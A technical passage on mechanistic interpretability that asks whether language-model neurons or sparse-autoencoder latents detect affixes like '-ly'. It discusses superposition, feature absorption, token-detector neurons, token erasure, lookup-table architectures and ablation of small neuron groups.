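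Averaging a neuron's activation for each vocabulary entry is one way to find out what it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues did this for their athlete neurons and found that most responded to anything connected with a sport, while the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

### Ten neurons for "-ly"

A small example shows how easily a union can pass for superposition. Take 10,000 tokens, of which 100 end in "ly". Each of ten neurons fires on a different ten of those 100 tokens and on nothing else. One neuron then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so

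F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.18.

A probe on all ten neurons can answer yes whenever any of them fires. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 1.

Now replace these with ten polysemantic neurons. Each fires on all 100 "-ly" tokens and on 900 others, which differ at random from neuron to neuron. One neuron has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. F1 treats precision and recall alike, so the score is again 0.18. A probe on several of these neurons does best by answering yes only when all of them fire, because few other tokens set off every neuron at once. The expected scores are:

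| Neurons in the probe | F1, union | F1, superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both sets of neurons start with a failing F1 score and reach a perfect one as neurons are added. Superposition needs fewer neurons in this example, but that depends on the numbers chosen. A union of three features would need only three neurons, and polysemantic neurons whose false alarms overlapped would need more than five. The F1 curve therefore can't be used to distinguish a union from superposition, but precision and recall can. Counting active neurons also works, because an "-ly" token activates one neuron in the union and all ten in superposition.

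Gurnee and colleagues' result for affixes is equally compatible with ten excellent neurons for parts of "-ly" and with no specialised neurons at all.

### Why exclusive features can share neurons cheaply

Features that share neurons interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model must not register it as the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the model must register each at its proper strength.

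The second problem is harder to solve with a neuron. Suppose features A and B have unit-length directions with a dot product of 0.3. Reading along A's direction gives 1 when only A is present, 0.3 when only B is present, and 1.3 when both are. A neuron that computes ReLU(z − 0.3), where z is the reading, removes the false signal from B. Its output is 0.7 for A alone and 0 for B alone. But when both are present, the output is 1.0, so A appears about 43% stronger than it is. Correcting this requires something like a second neuron that computes ReLU(z − 1), whose output a later layer can subtract from the first neuron's.

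Simultaneous interference matters less when features rarely occur together. If two features are each present 1% of the time, independently of each other, exactly one is present 1.98% of the time and both are present 0.01% of the time. Such interference is therefore a minor problem for rare, unrelated features, and it never arises between mutually exclusive ones.

Phrases of a fixed length are an extreme case, since only one two-token phrase can end at a given position. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for one neuron each. But there are many more small sets of neurons than single neurons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, note that if each concept has its own set of at most k neurons, the number of such sets limits the number of concepts. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons,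 which make about 92 billion sets of up to three. Zhang and colleagues add that having enough sets doesn't guarantee that the neurons can distinguish the concepts.

### Three neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this kind of sharing using 21 two-word phrases, including "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". For each phrase, they used 2,000 short texts that ended in it and 8,000 that contained only one of its words. They found many individual neurons that each identified a phrase almost perfectly on these data.

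The neurons looked much less specific on ordinary text. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model fired on "prime factors", but also on "International Coven" and many other fragments. The strongest examples alone were misleading. In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were pieces of German words beginning "Schönhe", which would suggest a highly specialised neuron.

In Pythia 1B, the summed activation of three neurons picks out the phrase "social security", although some other triggers activate the individual neurons more strongly. Those triggers mostly differ from neuron to neuron, so almost nothing else produces as high a sum. The neurons fire together on the same phrase, so the result can't be explained as a union of separate cases, each detected by a different neuron.

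In the early layers of Pythia 1B, the 50 best neurons for a phrase predicted it better than the 50 best random mixtures, which also counts against the embedding account. However, the model may spread a phrase over more than three neurons, even if a classifier needs no more than that. When Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes by prediction error instead of F1, adding neurons kept helping for longer.

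This is good evidence that language models use superposition, but weak evidence that they use it for affixes. Some part of the network has to combine the two words of "social security", but detecting an affix requires no such combination when the word is a single token.

Affixes are also less suited to sharing neurons than single tokens are. Only one token can occupy a position, but that token can have more than one affix. "Unfriendly" has both "un-" and "-ly", and "rewrites" has both "re-" and "-s". A token can't end in both "ly" and "ed", or begin with both "un" and "re", but most beginnings can occur with most endings. So if models do put affixes in superposition, we should expect "-ly" to share neurons with "-ed" more readily than with "un-".

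### A "starts with S" unit that misses "short"

Studies of first letters show how a general unit can share a token-determined feature with units for particular tokens. The units in these studies belong to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained on a language model's activations. An SAE reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, using as few as possible. Researchers call its units latents, and L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.

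In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs learn a latent for each first letter. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the residual stream at "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. Then they searched a public collection of SAEs for the latent that best matched each probe. Some latents seemed to track first letters, but no SAE's latents classified tokens as well as the probes did.

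In one SAE, latent 6510 fired on most tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on " short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when it fires, so it contributed about as much to the "starts with S" signal. Setting latent 1085 to zero made the model much less confident that " short" starts with "S". After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, zeroing it had no significant effect.

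This is called feature absorption, and a calculation shows why SAE training encourages it. Let f and s be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The model's vector for "sand" contains f, and its vector for "short" is f + s. In the solution without absorption, one latent detects f and adds it to the reconstruction, and another does the same for s. "Short" activates both latents, for a total activation of 2.

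In the absorbed solution, the general latent reads f − s and writes f, while the "short" latent reads s and writes f + s:

- For "sand", the general latent outputs ReLU(1) = 1 and the "short" latent outputs 0, so the reconstruction is f.
- For "short", the general latent outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and the "short" latent outputs 1, so the reconstruction is f + s.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but "short" now needs a total activation of 1 instead of 2. Training that penalises activation will therefore lead to the absorbed solution, even though the general latent then fails to activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove this for any pair of features in which one implies the other. In a toy network where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, they still found a weaker form of absorption.

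They also found ordinary feature splitting, in which several finer latents replace a general one. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L". Using two latents instead of one raised a sparse probe's F1 for that letter by about 0.08, while extra latents for "N" made almost no difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) raises the possibility that the model represents "is letter L" as a union, "capital L or lowercase L". If so, the split would reflect the model's own categories.

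### How common is absorption?

Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the probe recognised its first letter, the main latents were all silent, and one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. That latent also had to point at least slightly in the probe's direction. To get an absorption rate, they divided the number of absorbed tokens by the number the probe got right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some trained on Llama and Qwen models, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. They probably underestimated absorption, because their strict definition ignores cases where two latents share the absorbed feature.

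SAEBench, a standard set of tests, later replaced ablation with a measurement of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the threshold as 40% of the signal. The new measure works in late layers, where ablation fails because attention has already moved information about the letter to another position. But it no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbing latent, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

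Using a less sparse SAE reduces absorption but lowers precision. In the 2024 study, the best first-letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 also fired on many words that start with other letters.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reduced absorption without raising L0. They require the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full SAE. A general latent in the first set can't stay inactive on "short", because the specific latent that would replace it isn't in that set. With 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design.

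*Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that this training worsens a different fault, in which the general latent picks up part of the specific features that accompany it. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the method helps, but the argument holds only under the added assumption that the first latent lines up with the general feature. The method has still spread, and Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use it, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

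### From latents to neurons

The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 shows that absorption depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE, since the language model was the same in both cases. A linear probe could also read a "starts with S" signal from the model's residual stream, even for " short". The gap was therefore in the SAE's description of the model and isn't evidence of a gap in the model's representation.

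This makes the first-letter studies indirect evidence about neurons. Ordinary language-model training has no penalty for each active neuron, so it lacks the pressure that causes absorption in SAEs. Transcoders are a little closer to the model's neurons, because they imitate an MLP layer's output from its input, while SAEs reconstruct a vector. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports an absorption score of 28.6 for one kind of transcoder at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 36.3 for SAEs. The spreads were 13 and 20 points, so the difference may mean little. Transcoders also have a sparsity constraint, unlike the model's neurons.

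The way general and specific units substitute for each other could carry over to neurons, because an MLP layer's output is also a sum of vectors, one for each active neuron. If a neuron for "only" writes the "-ly" signal along with everything else about the word, a general "-ly" neuron adds nothing new when it fires on "only". Training might then leave the general neuron inactive on "only", though it doesn't have to.

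A few such exceptions could badly distort a probe's score, because common words make up much of any text. Suppose a neuron fires on every "-ly" token in the vocabulary except 20 common ones, and on nothing else. If those 20 account for 60% of the "-ly" words in a text, the neuron's recall on that text is only 0.4 and its F1 is 0.57. On a list of 500 "-ly" tokens that includes those 20 and counts each token once, the same neuron would have a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.98. A researcher who finds an "-ly" neuron with a mediocre score should therefore check whether the words it misses have neurons of their own.

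## Why do models have neurons for single tokens?

Two surveys of other model families found many neurons for individual tokens. The argument that a model needs no neuron for anything the embedding already supplies would rule these out as well as neurons for affixes, because the embedding supplies the current token's identity. The purpose of these neurons matters here because a good reason to have one for "school" may not apply to "-ly".

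### Neurons that reappear in five models

In their 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that independently trained models have in common, expecting these to be easier to interpret than the rest. They used five GPT-2 medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens and measured how closely each neuron in one model matched the neurons in the other four. A neuron's score was its excess correlation, averaged over those four models:

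excess = (highest correlation with any neuron) − (highest correlation with any random mixture of a layer's neurons).

The second term estimates how good a match would be if individual neurons had no special status. Of the 98,304 neurons in one model, 1,253 (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5, a threshold the researchers admit is arbitrary. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These "universal" neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of dedicated neurons.

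After inspecting many of them by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test compares a neuron's activation v with a yes-or-no label, such as "contains a digit", and calculates how much of the variation in v the label explains:

1 − [(1 − β) × Var(v when the label is no) + β × Var(v when the label is yes)] / Var(v),

where β is the share of tokens labelled yes. The result is 1 if the label fully determines the activation and 0 if it explains nothing.

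The most common type of universal neuron in the survey was the unigram neuron, which fires on one word or word piece and almost nothing else. Most unigram neurons were in the first two layers, and many had near duplicates that fired on the same word. Some duplicates responded differently depending on whether the string was a whole word, the start of a longer word or a piece from the middle of one. The survey provides little information about the 98.7% of neurons that were not universal.

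The alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters also passed the universality threshold. They are closer to affix neurons because each responds to many tokens with shared spelling. But whether a neuron for "S" is better described as detecting the letter or the property "starts with S" depends on the text. Suppose it outputs 5 on the letter itself, 1 on other tokens that begin with "S", and 0 on everything else. If 0.1% of tokens are the letter and 4.9% are the other "S" tokens, the label "is the letter S" explains 34% of the variation in the neuron's output and "starts with S" explains 78%. In text full of initials and formulas, those shares of tokens might be 1% and 4%, and the first label would explain 86% and the second 55%.

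Either way, these neurons are hard to reconcile with the embedding argument. Linear probes and interventions gave good evidence that first letters can be read from GPT-J's embeddings. If the same is true of GPT-2, its alphabet neurons detect something that later layers could already read from the embeddings.

Gurnee and colleagues also found many individual neurons that fire selectively on grammatical features, including plurals and verb forms. Unlike the unigram neurons, these were not concentrated in any part of the network. The grammatical labels came from software that annotates grammar, so a plural neuron need not respond to the letter "s". Still, these plural neurons suggest that the previous year's claim, that affixes are unlikely to have dedicated neurons, holds at most for spelling.

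### Token detectors in larger models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Most OPT neurons are exactly zero when they aren't active, because the models use ReLU, which makes it easy to list the tokens that trigger each one. A neuron counted as a token detector if it met three conditions on a sample of over 5 million tokens:

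- At most five token types account for at least 95% of its activations.
- It fires at least 95% of the time when one of its detected tokens appears.
- Those detected tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, a small share of its neurons, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Larger models generally had more detectors. In the smaller models, the number per layer rose and then fell with depth, while models with 13 billion parameters or more had many detectors from the first layer. No layer of the largest model covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together covered over 10,000, because each layer's detectors mostly responded to different tokens than the detectors in earlier layers did.

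Many detectors respond to several forms of one word. One fires on "school", "schools" and "schooling", with or without capitals, so it ignores the suffixes that a suffix neuron would detect. The survey couldn't have found a suffix neuron, because a neuron that fires on hundreds of "-ly" tokens fails the first condition. The count of 5,351 shows that models have neurons for token identity, but it isn't evidence for or against affix neurons.

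The survey weakens one reason to expect models to avoid redundant neurons, which is that neurons are scarce. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a collection of over 20 million tokens. Some of these neurons may respond to very rare patterns, but a layer with so many idle neurons has room for an affix detector. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns, such as particular words, and that there are few enough of these for some to have their own neurons.

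Architecture also matters. The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons and didn't show the same sparse responses to tokens. It normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP layer, while the other OPT models normalise it before. A result about dedicated neurons in one model may therefore not carry over to another, even in the same family.

### A second embedding

One explanation, suggested by Gurnee and colleagues, is that the embedding may not contain all the relevant information about a token, so the model uses neurons in the first MLP layer to build an "extended" embedding with more capacity.

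In Pythia, this description is literally true of the first MLP layer, because its only input is the current token's embedding. After the first block, the residual stream is

h = e(t) + m(t) + (output of the first attention layer),

where t is the token, e(t) is its embedding and m(t) is the output of the first MLP layer. Someone could calculate m(t) once for every entry in the vocabulary, store the results in a table and delete the neurons, and the model would make exactly the same predictions.

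Neurons for single tokens let a model use one vector for a token in the first attention layer and another in later layers. The first attention layer reads only e(t), and the neurons then add m(t). If the embedding table contained e(t) + m(t) instead, the first attention layer would receive the sum too. The neurons don't widen the residual stream, so the "extended" embedding has the same number of dimensions as the original.

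Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) offer experimental support in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted individual layers (attention and MLP together) from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, except that deleting the first layer was catastrophic and left the models spreading their predictions over many tokens. They infer that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer.

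This evidence is weaker than the argument from Pythia's architecture. Deleting the layer also removes the attention output, so the damage may not come from the neurons. Catastrophic damage also isn't specific to the start of the network. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect, although the last layer is certainly not an extension of the embedding. The experiment shows that later layers depend on the first layer's output, but it doesn't show that this output is mainly information about single tokens.

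The idea of a second embedding fits GPT-2, whose unigram neurons are mostly in the first two layers, better than it fits OPT. In the smaller OPT models, the number of detectors kept rising after the first layer, and in the largest, later layers had detectors for thousands of new tokens. A second embedding would have to extend well beyond the first MLP layer to explain them.

### One table for reading and writing

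Another possible reason is that some models use the same table at both ends. GPT-2 has one matrix that supplies the embedding of the current token and also scores candidates for the next. To score token j, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream and j's row in the table. If no layer did anything, the score of j after token i would be

e(j) · e(i).

This would predict text badly. If all the embeddings had the same length, the current token would always score highest as the next token. The scores would also be symmetric, so "York" would get the same score after "New" as "New" would after "York".

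A token neuron could solve both problems for one word. Suppose it fires with strength 1 on "New" and writes −e(New) + e(York). The stream then becomes

e(New) − e(New) + e(York) = e(York),

and the model predicts "York". A separate output table would remove the built-in preference for repeating a token, so the model would have less need for such neurons.

However, the model doesn't need a separate neuron for each token to remove embeddings. A neuron that is active on almost every token behaves nearly linearly. If its output weights point against its input weights, it shrinks whatever lies along its input weights, regardless of the token. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons like this, mostly in the first quarter of the network. Almost all the neurons that fired very often had nearly opposite input and output weights. They list this among the results they don't fully understand, so it is only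 possible evidence that these neurons remove embeddings for all tokens. Even so, a few hundred such neurons could subtract part of every embedding, so shared weights are a poor explanation for thousands of single-token detectors.

A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with shared tables and one with separate tables, and count the token neurons in each. None of these studies did this. Lad and colleagues mention shared weights, but only to speculate that they explain the unusually strong attention output in GPT-2's final layers. Shared weights may well affect how many token neurons a model has, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

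### Turning a noisy signal into a clean one

Neurons could also sharpen a weak signal. On the circle of 26 letters, for example, every letter was linearly readable, but the readings barely differed between letters.

Suppose the reading for a feature averages 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. That is clear enough for one yes-or-no decision. But suppose a later neuron adds up the readings of 20 such features to check whether any is present. If the errors are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.9, almost as large as the signal from one feature. Now put a neuron that computes

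ReLU(2z − 1)

in front of each reading z. It outputs 1 on average when the feature is present, and exactly 0 in more than 99% of cases when the feature is absent. Most of the noise disappears because absent features no longer contribute any.

The universal neurons in GPT-2 are well suited to turning a token's embedding into a clear on-off signal. Gurnee and colleagues found that they typically have large negative biases, which keep them inactive unless their input is unusually high. GPT-2 and OPT also get position from a table, by adding a learned vector for each position in the text. Yet the smallest OPT model still has neurons that turn these vectors into clear on-off signals. Voita and colleagues found ten in its second layer that each switch on in particular ranges of positions and together cover them all.

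Gurnee and colleagues also found position neurons. They considered these unexpected, as they did the unigram neurons, and call them "potentially unexpected" because the position table could have learned their outputs directly. Sharpening partly explains why models have such neurons. If the embedding tables gave a clean signal for every position or token feature, those signals would take up room in the residual stream from the start, whereas a neuron can produce one when it is needed.

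Comparing each token detector's input and output weights could help show whether it sharpens a signal or erases it. A neuron that only sharpens a signal should write in roughly the same direction it reads from, and one that erases the signal should write in the opposite direction. The outputs of most of OPT's token detectors do not look like simple sharpening.

### Removing the current token

Voita and colleagues multiplied each detector's output vector by the model's output vocabulary matrix, which shows how firing the neuron changes the score of each possible next token. They looked at the tokens with the largest increases and also at those with the largest decreases, which earlier work had mostly ignored. Three examples from the largest model are:

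| Tokens that trigger the neuron | Among the next tokens it promotes | Among the next tokens it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| title, titles | holder, sponsor | title, titles |
| weather | patterns, conditions | weather |
| school, schools, schooling | girl, boy, district | school, schools |

For over 80% of the token detectors, the neuron's output pointed away from the tokens that triggered it. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons explicitly remove information about the current token to make room for a prediction of the next one. The residual stream encodes the current token at the start of the network and the prediction at the end.

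The measurement supports the narrower conclusion that lowering the score of "school" makes the model less likely to write "school" twice in a row. If the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, this also subtracts some of the embedding of "school". If the tables are separate, the output direction for "school" could be quite different from its input embedding, and a neuron could prevent the repetition without changing the embedding. Even when the directions match, the neuron may remove only part of the signal. Showing that it erases the token requires checking whether the token becomes harder to recover.

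Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, made this check in other models. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens to identify the current token, its neighbours and the next token from the residual stream at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually across layers. But at the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy fell sharply within the first layers. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and the model appears to discard these fragments soon after it processes the last one. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model combines the pieces into one word.

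The sharp drop occurs where the model has to combine tokens, whereas most token detectors respond to complete words. If detectors quickly erased every token they detected, one might expect sharp drops for many ordinary words too. Feucht and colleagues saw no such pattern for other tokens, though averaging could hide a drop limited to a few thousand words. They also didn't look for the neurons responsible. The two studies describe different kinds of erasure in different models, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

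The drop isn't a reliable marker of word-building either. Feucht and colleagues used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences the models treat as units. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered were multi-token words or names, but in Llama-3-8b only 5% were. They note that Llama-3's vocabulary is four times as large, and that the sequences recovered from it were often longer expressions.

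A model could discard a token's identity but keep some of its features, such as the fact that it was an adverb. The probes for inflection suggested something like this, since lemmas became harder to read in later layers while tense and number stayed readable. If the model removes the token's identity but keeps its affix, a token detector might help with the removal, but an affix neuron would not.

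### From a token to its likely successors

The promoted tokens in the table suggest a simpler explanation, that a token detector stores what usually follows its token. "Weather" often precedes "patterns" or "conditions", and the "weather" neuron raises the scores of both. This explanation is compatible with removal, since the same output vector can lower one token's score while raising others.

The embedding is also a table, but the model still needs neurons to look up likely next tokens because a linear map from the embedding is too limited. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. If the model scored next tokens using only a linear map from the embedding, the table of pair scores could have a rank of at most d, the width of the residual stream, which is 1,024 in GPT-2 medium. Roughly speaking, the model would have to describe what follows each of the 50,000 tokens as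 a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns. That works for broad tendencies, such as nouns following adjectives, but not for thousands of unrelated pairs, such as "patterns" following "weather".

A token neuron adds an exception for one word, such as "weather". Let a(t) be the neuron's activation on token t, and let v be its effect on the scores of all possible next tokens. The neuron adds a(t) × v to those scores. Since a(t) is zero for almost every token except "weather", the neuron leaves predictions after almost all other tokens unchanged. A linear function of the embedding usually can't do this. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so most embeddings overlap at least slightly with that of "weather", and a linear correction for "weather" would also change predictions after other words. The neuron avoids this because its threshold keeps small overlaps from activating it.

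This reason doesn't carry over to affixes. Suppose every token ending in "ly" should raise the scores of the same set of adjectives. If the embedding has a clean "-ly" direction, a linear map can make this adjustment for all the "-ly" tokens at once, using only one of the d patterns. Thousands of separate exceptions for single tokens wouldn't fit into those d patterns. A model may therefore need a neuron for "weather" even though it doesn't need one for "-ly", so token neurons don't refute the 2023 conjecture. Alphabet neurons are still harder to explain this way, because "starts with S" would also use only one pattern.

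An affix neuron would still make sense if the affix needed different adjustments in different contexts or if its direction in the embedding was too noisy. It would also make sense on the output side. Lad and colleagues tested neurons in GPT-2 XL that raise or lower the probability of tokens ending in "ing". They gave the model 24 tokens of context and trained probes on these neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "ing". Probes on several neurons together were more accurate than a probe on any one of them, and some beat the model's own average accuracy.

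The embedding argument doesn't apply to neurons that help predict a suffix, because the next token's embedding isn't in the input yet. Anyone who finds an "-ing" neuron in a late layer therefore has to check whether it responds to the current token or helps predict the next one.

### Replacing neurons with tables

If token neurons only look things up, a table indexed by token should be able to do their work. Jie, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Lookup Experts*, built models that come close to testing this. Their starting point was a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses which of them to use for a given token. In the new design, each layer computes

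h′ = h + F(h) + g₁E₁(e) + … + gₙEₙ(e).

Here h is the residual stream, F is an ordinary MLP and e is the token's embedding. The experts E₁ to Eₙ take only the embedding as input, so each expert's output depends on the token alone. The router takes h as input, so the weights g₁ to gₙ depend on context. After training, Jie and colleagues calculated every expert's output for every token, stored the results in tables and discarded the experts' neurons. This didn't change the model's outputs, for the same reason that a table could replace the first MLP layer in Pythia.

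They trained models with Pythia's tokenizer on 100 billion tokens and tested them on eight benchmarks. The average scores were:

| Parameters active per token | Ordinary model | Ordinary mixture of 10 experts | Design with 4 lookup experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 38.8 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| 410 million | 41.8 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 1 billion | 44.3 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

The lookup models had more than twice as many parameters as the ordinary model during training, so comparing them isn't quite fair. A better comparison holds the number of parameters fixed and changes only the experts' input. At the smallest size, models whose experts read the full residual stream scored 41.5, and those whose experts read only the embedding scored 40.8. Adding the experts therefore raised the score by 2.7 points with context and 2.0 points without it.

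BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, inflates this result. Its scores moved erratically between versions and rose by 2.7 points when the experts lost access to context. Without BoolQ, the averages are 36.2 for the ordinary model, 39.1 with full access and 37.9 with embeddings only, so the experts keep about three fifths of the gain instead of three quarters. The largest loss, 2.6 points, was on LAMBADA, which tests word prediction from a broad context. Jie and colleagues do not report how much scores varied across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

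The router can mix a token's stored vectors differently in each context, so the design isn't a pure lookup either. For example, "bank" could get one mixture near "river" and another near "loan". With a single expert, the router's weight would always be 1 and the expert would be a simple table, but the smallest number of experts tested was two.

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, put the table inside the neuron. Many recent models, including Llama, use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream:

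a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. STEM replaces the second factor, u · x, with a number stored for that neuron and the current token. The first factor still depends on context, so it can turn the stored value up or down. In models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, Sadhukhan and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to about 3–4% over ordinary models, with a third fewer MLP parameters in use for each token. When they instead replaced the first factor with a table, performance fell.

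This suggests that a gated neuron can take much of its content from the token, as long as context controls how strongly it fires. Sadhukhan and colleagues also showed that the tables hold usable facts. When they gave the model the text "Country: Spain" but replaced the stored values for "Spain" with those for "Germany", it gave the capital as Berlin instead of Madrid.

However, STEM's tables are very large. For a layer of 8,192 neurons and a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would have about 410 million entries, although the model reads only one row for each token. The gains therefore show that extra storage indexed by token is useful, not that ordinary neurons were doing the same work before. Google's Gemma 3n models already use a related design. Sadhukhan and colleagues describe how these models keep the ordinary MLP and add a much smaller table to each layer. In one of these models, the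 table has 256 values per token and the MLP has 16,384 neurons.

Both experiments used newly trained models designed around token-indexed tables, so neither shows how much of an ordinary model's MLP is lookup. They also provide little evidence about affixes, because a table has a separate row for every token. The rows for "quickly" and "slowly" can hold similar values or completely different ones, and good benchmark scores don't show which.

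A researcher could answer the first question with an existing model, without retraining it. They could record each neuron's average activation on each token type in a layer, then run the model on new text, replacing each activation with the neuron's average for the current token. In Pythia's first block, the predictions wouldn't change at all, because the input to those neurons depends only on the current token. In later layers, any increase in prediction error would show how much the neurons' response to context matters. To test for an affix, the researcher could instead use one average for all "-ly" tokens. If the predictions barely changed, the neurons' contribution on those tokens would be common to the whole group rather than specific to "quickly" or "slowly".

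## Does removing a few neurons remove a suffix?

After the words "two independent normally", Llama-3.1-8B predicts "distributed" with near certainty. When Shilov and colleagues set eight neurons in the first two layers to zero, the model instead predicted "variables" with 99% probability. That word would be a sensible prediction after "two independent normal".

### A search that starts from predictions

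Shilov and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, didn't set out to find suffixes. They ran ten million prompts through the model, half of them from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen to cover things like code and quizzes. For each prompt, they took the model's top prediction for the next token and scored every neuron at the last position by

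|a × ∂ log p / ∂a|,

where a is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the top prediction. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron were silent. If a is 2 and log p rises by 0.3 per unit of a, the score is 0.6. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the neurons, whereas zeroing them one at a time would take a separate run for each of about 460,000.

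The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then linked two neurons if the pair appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1% of ten million prompts would coincide about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, so they would need about 1,250 coincidences to be linked. A clustering algorithm then divided the network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons, which the paper calls communities. The researchers ran it at six levels of fineness and pooled the results. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that scored highly on more than a fifth of the prompts.

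They tested the groups on nearly nine million new prompts. A group explains a prompt if, within some set of layers, it passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency, with the KL thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2. Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones must also shift the next-token probabilities by at least 0.7. Without this third test, any group would look sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction. If the model is certain of one token, an intervention that cuts that token's probability to p gives a divergence of −ln p, so 0.7 corresponds to a fall to about 50% and 0.2 to a fall to about 82%. In the "normally" example, the probability of "distributed" fell from about 100% to about 1% or less, a divergence of more than 4.

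### The two suffix groups

| | Plural "-s" | Adverbial "-ly" |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the group | 9 | 8 |
| Layers | 0 to 6 | 0 and 1 |
| All MLP neurons in those layers | 100,352 | 28,672 |
| Example prompt | Finally, some NGOs | two independent normally |
| Top prediction | are (13%) | distributed (100%) |
| Top prediction without the group | leaders (53%) | variables (99%) |

"Some NGO leaders" and "two independent normal variables" are both grammatical, so in each case the new prediction fits the word without its suffix. This fit is more informative than the size of the shift. Garbling the whole word would also have caused a large divergence, but the model would probably not have predicted a noun that fits the stem.

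The paper gives much less detail about these groups than about the one for "an", and it doesn't say on how many prompts either suffix group passed. The "-s" group must have passed on at least 100, because Shilov and colleagues sampled that many for a follow-up. They checked the "an" group on 8,000 prompts that ended in the article, whether or not the group had passed on them. They report no similar check for the suffixes, so the "-s" group might serve most plurals or only some. The "-ly" group could also be narrower than its label, because a quarter of the main data was mathematical text, where "normally distributed" is a stock phrase.

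The 2023 argument applies to a plural such as "NGOs" only if the plural is a single token. The paper doesn't report whether "NGOs" or "normally" is a single token. "Normally" probably is, because it is common, but "NGOs" is less certain.

It is also unclear whether the "-ly" group follows spelling or grammar. The lookalike words needed for a fair probe, such as "family" and "July", would help here too. If zeroing the eight neurons also damaged predictions after those words, spelling would be the better explanation. If it damaged predictions after "often" and "soon", the group would be used for adverbs in general.

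### Does one neuron do most of the work?

A group of eight or nine neurons could contain one that detects the suffix very well and several that contribute little. Shilov and colleagues tested this on the "an" group by removing all but the always-on neurons from its six layers, then restoring every possible subset of the group's six members on 100 prompts. With none restored, the average divergence was 4.56. Restoring a single neuron in layer 14 reduced it to 0.68, and adding one in layer 5 reduced it to 0.07, almost as good as the full group. Yet removing the layer 14 neuron from the full group does no more harm than removing any other member.

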